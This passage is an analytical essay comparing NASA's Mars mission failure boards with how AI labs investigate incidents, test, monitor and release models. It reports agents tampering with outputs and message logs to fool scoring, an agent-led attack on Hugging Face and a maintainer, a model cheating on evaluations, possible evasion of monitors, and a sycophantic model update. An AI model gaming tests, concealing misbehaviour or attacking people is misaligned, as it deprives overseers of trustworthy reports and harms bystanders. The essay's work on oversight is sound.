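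OpenAI had the right to redact METR's report, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's own publication, states that except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also worked without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. These are good signs, but METR had access only because OpenAI agreed to it, which gives METR some reason to be tactful if it wants to be invited back.

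The AI investigators could read what the agents had done and much of their reasoning, whereas the Casani board had no data from the lander's descent. Some of these records should be read with care, because OpenAI found that its agents had sometimes tried to tamper with their own outputs and message logs to fool the automated scoring. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors relied on.

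Investigators also learn a lot by recreating what happened. Engineers unfolded the legs of a similar spacecraft and found out how the lander had probably failed. AISI learned the most about Mythos 5 by putting it back into a copy of the test. Nobody could do the same with the model that had led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to its files. This was a sensible precaution, but it made the attack harder to explain.

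California is the only investigator on the list that could legally demand evidence, and it served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. But California is trying to win a case, and a company that expects to go to court has good reason to say as little as possible. METR has called for something closer to an accident inquiry. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to systematically record such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. AISI is giving METR access to its transcripts for such a review.

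Even METR's proposal concentrates on why the models misbehaved and how their training and use led to it. The Mars boards also asked how many people worked on the project, how many hours they worked and what managers cut to save money, and so they found links between the budget and the way JPL ran Mars '98. No published investigation of an AI incident has yet covered these questions as thoroughly, so the lack of a documented link to haste is only weak evidence that haste played no part.

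## Which of NASA's failures and safeguards apply to AI labs

AI labs have repeated at least two of the failures behind the Mars losses. They have tested models in conditions unlike real use, and their staff have seen warnings without stopping the work. The evidence is more mixed on thin margins, projects that declare their own concerns resolved, overstretched experts, and advocacy mistaken for risk assessment. Labs now face closer scrutiny from outside evaluators and new laws, but each company still mostly decides what to do about a problem and when to release a model.

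### How well each failure matches the evidence

Of NASA's failures, unrealistic testing is the one with the strongest evidence that it applies to AI labs. Anthropic ran its chemistry and biology tests of Mythos 5 on an earlier version, and AISI found out how Mythos 5 behaved on a long, frustrating task only when the model attacked real people. Labs can choose to test more realistically. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave outside testers of o3 both early versions and the final candidates for launch. METR (2026) tested the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked the usual safeguards.

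There is also good evidence that AI labs have not heeded warnings, though most of it comes from OpenAI. A formal alert did not stop the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, so a lab that copies JPL's anomaly reports would also need a rule about when staff must stop. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, a difficulty NASA did not have. It wants labs to treat their monitoring tools as critical to security.

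The evidence on margin is mixed. A lab's most important margin is probably the spare time between the planned end of testing and the release, which labs do not publish. The closest public figures show how long outside testers had. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected them with an AI model's help and spot-checked the results:

| Model | Outside tester | Time for testing |
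|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for developers of advanced models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests. None of these testers had that long, although the labs may have spent longer on their own tests. Apollo Research, another testing group, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

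But labs can also create margin by slowing down. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, to improve safety. The managers of Mars '98 could not slow down. So outside testers clearly work with little margin, while it is plausible but not established that the labs' own testing also lacks margin.

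Labs may also close concerns too easily. OpenAI's managers launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite their expert testers' doubts. OpenAI handled the review of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, much better. Before the release, outside experts reviewed its method for finding out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by retraining it, and they recommended changes. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company adopted some of the changes, recorded which ones, and explained why it rejected the rest. METR published its own account of the recommendations and OpenAI's response.

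This is very close to what the Casani board wanted. But it is one review that OpenAI chose to publicise, and outsiders cannot see how labs handle most internal concerns. Investigators found the weak closures on Mars '98 only because they could read the project's records.

There is even less evidence that experts at AI labs are overstretched. Jan Leike complained that his team at OpenAI lacked computing power, which is not the same as lacking people. Outsiders, unlike the Casani board, cannot look up how many hours a lab's safety staff work or how many important tasks depend on one person. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three main topics for outside assessments: how models misbehave, whether they could get away with serious harm, and how much AI speeds up research. Assessors could also ask about workload with little extra effort.

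At least one AI lab has let advocacy influence its risk assessments. The nearest equivalent to JPL's uncritical support for Mars '98 is a published risk report that reassures readers more than its evidence justifies. METR reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

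Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and it later gave METR a private version of its August report that was less reassuring than the public one. JPL's managers gave Headquarters nothing comparable. Cotra argues more broadly that companies' safety claims are usually too vague to verify or disprove, which would make it hard to detect advocacy at labs that publish less than Anthropic does.

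### Where a lab differs from a Mars mission

The positions of the planets fixed the launch date for Mars '98, but AI labs choose their own release dates. That should make "if not ready, do not launch" much easier for labs to follow. Like the managers of Deep Space 1, a lab's managers can take more time if they need it.

But managers who can postpone a date can also bring it forward, and NASA did not risk losing customers to a rival that reached Mars first. From February to June 2026, Anthropic released a new model every 31 days on average. Testing each model for the 20 business days in the European code, or 28 calendar days, would take nearly the whole gap between releases.

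The leading labs also have far more money than Mars '98 did, so a tight budget is probably not the cause of their problems. They look more like JPL in 2022, when the Psyche mission was short of experienced people. Money still helps, as it did with Spirit and Opportunity, and a lab can buy computing power to run more tests at once.

People with experienced judgement are harder to hire quickly. A lab that hires testers from outside groups may also weaken the groups meant to check its work. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but the team for its autumn study of Anthropic was still very small.

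Software is easier to repair than a spacecraft. OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update within days, but NASA could not repair Mars Polar Lander after it crashed. Still, a lab can't repair a fault until someone finds it, and a repair can't undo an attack that has already happened. A lab also can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, once it has published them or someone has stolen them. Releasing weights is therefore much more like launching a spacecraft, and the same standard of testing makes sense for both.

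The lander's touchdown rule and OpenAI's rule against sycophancy were both written down, but nobody had tested for either. Testing a spacecraft and testing an AI model are therefore more alike than they seem, even though spacecraft engineers can test against a precise specification and labs have no complete specification of good behaviour.

A more serious difference is that models can notice tests. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and the model also cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate how long a software task can be, measured by the time a person would need, before the model fails half the time. The answer depended mostly on what METR did with the cheating:

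| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR trusts |

METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. NASA's engineers did not have to treat a good test result as a possible sign of concealment. Realistic testing matters at least as much for AI as for spacecraft, but passing a test is weaker evidence that an AI model will behave well.

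NASA lost money and science in the Mars failures, but no bystanders were injured. In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company and a volunteer software maintainer, neither of whom had agreed to the risk. This undermines the argument that many cheap attempts are worth some failures, at least for models that can cause serious harm, because the lab gets most of the benefit while other people bear part of the harm. The boards' safeguards still apply, but they may not be enough because they left the final decision with NASA and its project managers. That arrangement is easier to accept when the likely loss is NASA's own spacecraft.

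### The case for iterative release

Some AI developers argue that frequent releases are safer than long periods of private testing. Under this approach, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, a lab releases a model, watches how people use it, and applies what it learns to the next one. NASA could not do much of this with a Mars lander, so if the argument is right, AI labs may be wrong to conclude from NASA's Mars missions that they need long checks before release.

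Testing before release can miss rare faults. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have only about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99999^10,000). In five million real conversations, it would happen about 50 times. Users also ask for things that no tester would think of, so a larger test programme would still miss some faults.

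Monitoring real use also helps with models that can detect tests, because it is the best way to learn how they behave when they aren't being tested. METR says OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol revealed relevant incidents. METR also thinks testing before release cannot establish whether a model is just getting better at evading its monitors.

Frequent releases also keep each step small. If a lab releases a slightly better model every month, users and security teams can adapt, and the lab can probably trace a new problem to a recent change. If it waits a year, all the changes arrive at once. Delaying a release may not avoid the danger either. In a January 2025 post, METR argued that models can be dangerous before public release, because a lab's staff may already be using them or someone may steal them.

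Goldin justified small missions in a similar way, and he was right that organisations learn from flying. But they can learn from a failure only if somebody sees it, the damage is limited, and the next attempt can be different. Mars Polar Lander failed the first condition because it sent no data during its descent. The GPT-4o update mostly met all three, although some users may have acted on bad advice before OpenAI withdrew the update. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would fail the second condition, and a lab should not wait to learn from its users that a model can do this.

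The argument is therefore convincing for ordinary faults in models that the lab can monitor and withdraw. It supports releasing a model in stages, first to staff and then to a small share of users, more than shortening tests. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, before any public release, so a lab needs some checks before it lets a model act, even internally.

### Evaluators who work inside the labs

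The labs' new arrangements resemble the Stephenson board's plan to place assurance staff inside projects, except that the evaluators come from outside the labs and can report to the public.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company they assess.

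According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

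For METR's November study of Anthropic's pace, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This was a much broader right than the October terms describe, which may be because the work had begun in August. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could see roughly how much was missing, but the redactions kept them from checking the conclusion.

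Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other labs could then copy methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones.

OpenAI has also loosened its terms. The contract excerpts it published in November 2025 required testers to get its written approval before publishing. In June 2026, OpenAI could still legally block METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

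In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. If a lab releases a new model every month or two, a warning delayed by six weeks may concern a model the lab has already replaced.

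SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Amodei had compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a government.

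Gyges is right that METR lacks authority over the companies, and that makes the comparison with banks misleading. The point about independence is fair but matters less. METR takes no payment for this work, although it accepts free use of the companies' models, and it has publicly criticised both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports. The Mars boards were hardly independent either. An evaluator that can't make a company wait can still be useful if it sees the evidence and can publish what it finds.

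### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following its voluntary code of practice. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, and to test it with the kind of tools and setup they expect people to use. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements by imposing fines, restricting a model's sale or having it withdrawn. However, the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both attacks in July 2026 happened during tests.

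California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks and whether outsiders took part. They must report the most serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law does not set a minimum testing time.

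One of the law's less prominent rules is the closest legal match to the Casani board's advice on closure. Large developers must let employees who work on serious risks report dangers anonymously, and must tell anyone who files a report each month what the company has done about it. The rule covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of the law, so a company would not have to send these updates to a tester who reported that a chatbot seemed too flattering.

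New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final agreement dropped the ban.

| Arrangement | Who closes a finding | Who can delay a release | Whether anyone must test the released version |
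|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, though METR can publicly disagree | Anthropic | METR has wide access, but the known terms do not settle this |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI, though assessors can publish | OpenAI | Depends on each assessor's scope |
| EU AI Act and code | The developer, but the Commission can demand changes | The developer before launch; the Commission can act afterwards | The code asks for realistic tests |
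| California and New York | The developer | The developer | No specific rule |

None of these arrangements routinely requires an outsider's approval before a release. The Casani board wanted someone outside the project to run the reviews and see the answers, though it did not want reviewers to have a veto. The laws mostly require labs to disclose what they did, which can embarrass a careless company, but usually only after the model is in use.

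### A release review under the Casani board's rules

OpenAI's launch of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a useful case to rework, because the company has described what went wrong in some detail. Under the Casani board's rules, the review might have gone like this:

1. Before training ends, the team writes a review plan. It lists OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave and names a test for each. The rule against sycophancy has no test, so somebody has to write one or explain its absence.
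2. A senior researcher from outside the product team chairs the review.
3. Testers use the version that users will get, with the same instructions, memory and tools. If the team changes the model afterwards, it repeats the affected tests.
4. Testers try to provoke the fault. They write 200 messages in which the user is wrong, angry or about to do something rash, and send them to the old and new models. Suppose the old model flatters the user 20 times and the new one 50 times. Chance would produce a gap that wide only about once in 10,000 tries.
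5. An expert tester says that the model feels slightly off. The chair records this as a concern, and the product team has to answer it.
6. The team replies that users in the trial liked the new model. This answer goes back to the tester, who can object that the trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which training had taught the model to earn.
7. If the reviewers still can't tell what is wrong, they ask for more testing and a second review. The tester cannot block the launch but can take the objection to senior managers.
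8. The managers responsible for the launch sign a decision that lists any concerns still open.

The last step, a manager's signature, follows the Young team's recommendation, in its summary for NASA, that every accountable manager assess and accept a project's risks. A signature would not improve the model, but a manager might hesitate to sign a statement that "expert testers think something is wrong and we do not know what".

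If these steps added three working days to each major update, five updates in a year would take OpenAI 15 more working days. The steps would probably have caught the problem. Even without the sycophancy test, which is easy to suggest in hindsight, the sixth step would have exposed the weakness in the user trial.

The seventh step is the weakest, because a senior manager could still decide to launch, as happened with Deep Space 2. Since a faulty model can harm people outside the company, a lab could reasonably go further than the board did. For example, the chair could be allowed to hold a release for two working days while somebody investigates, and the chief executive would then decide in writing. A false alarm would delay the release by two working days. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after severe alerts follows a similar principle.

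OpenAI could then have released the update to 1% of its weekly users, or about five million people, measured flattery directly, and withdrawn the model if flattery reached a level agreed in advance. Far fewer people would have used the flattering version before OpenAI noticed the problem. Before closing the tester's concern, someone outside the product team would have repeated the 200 messages on the repaired model. Psyche lacked this kind of follow-up check.
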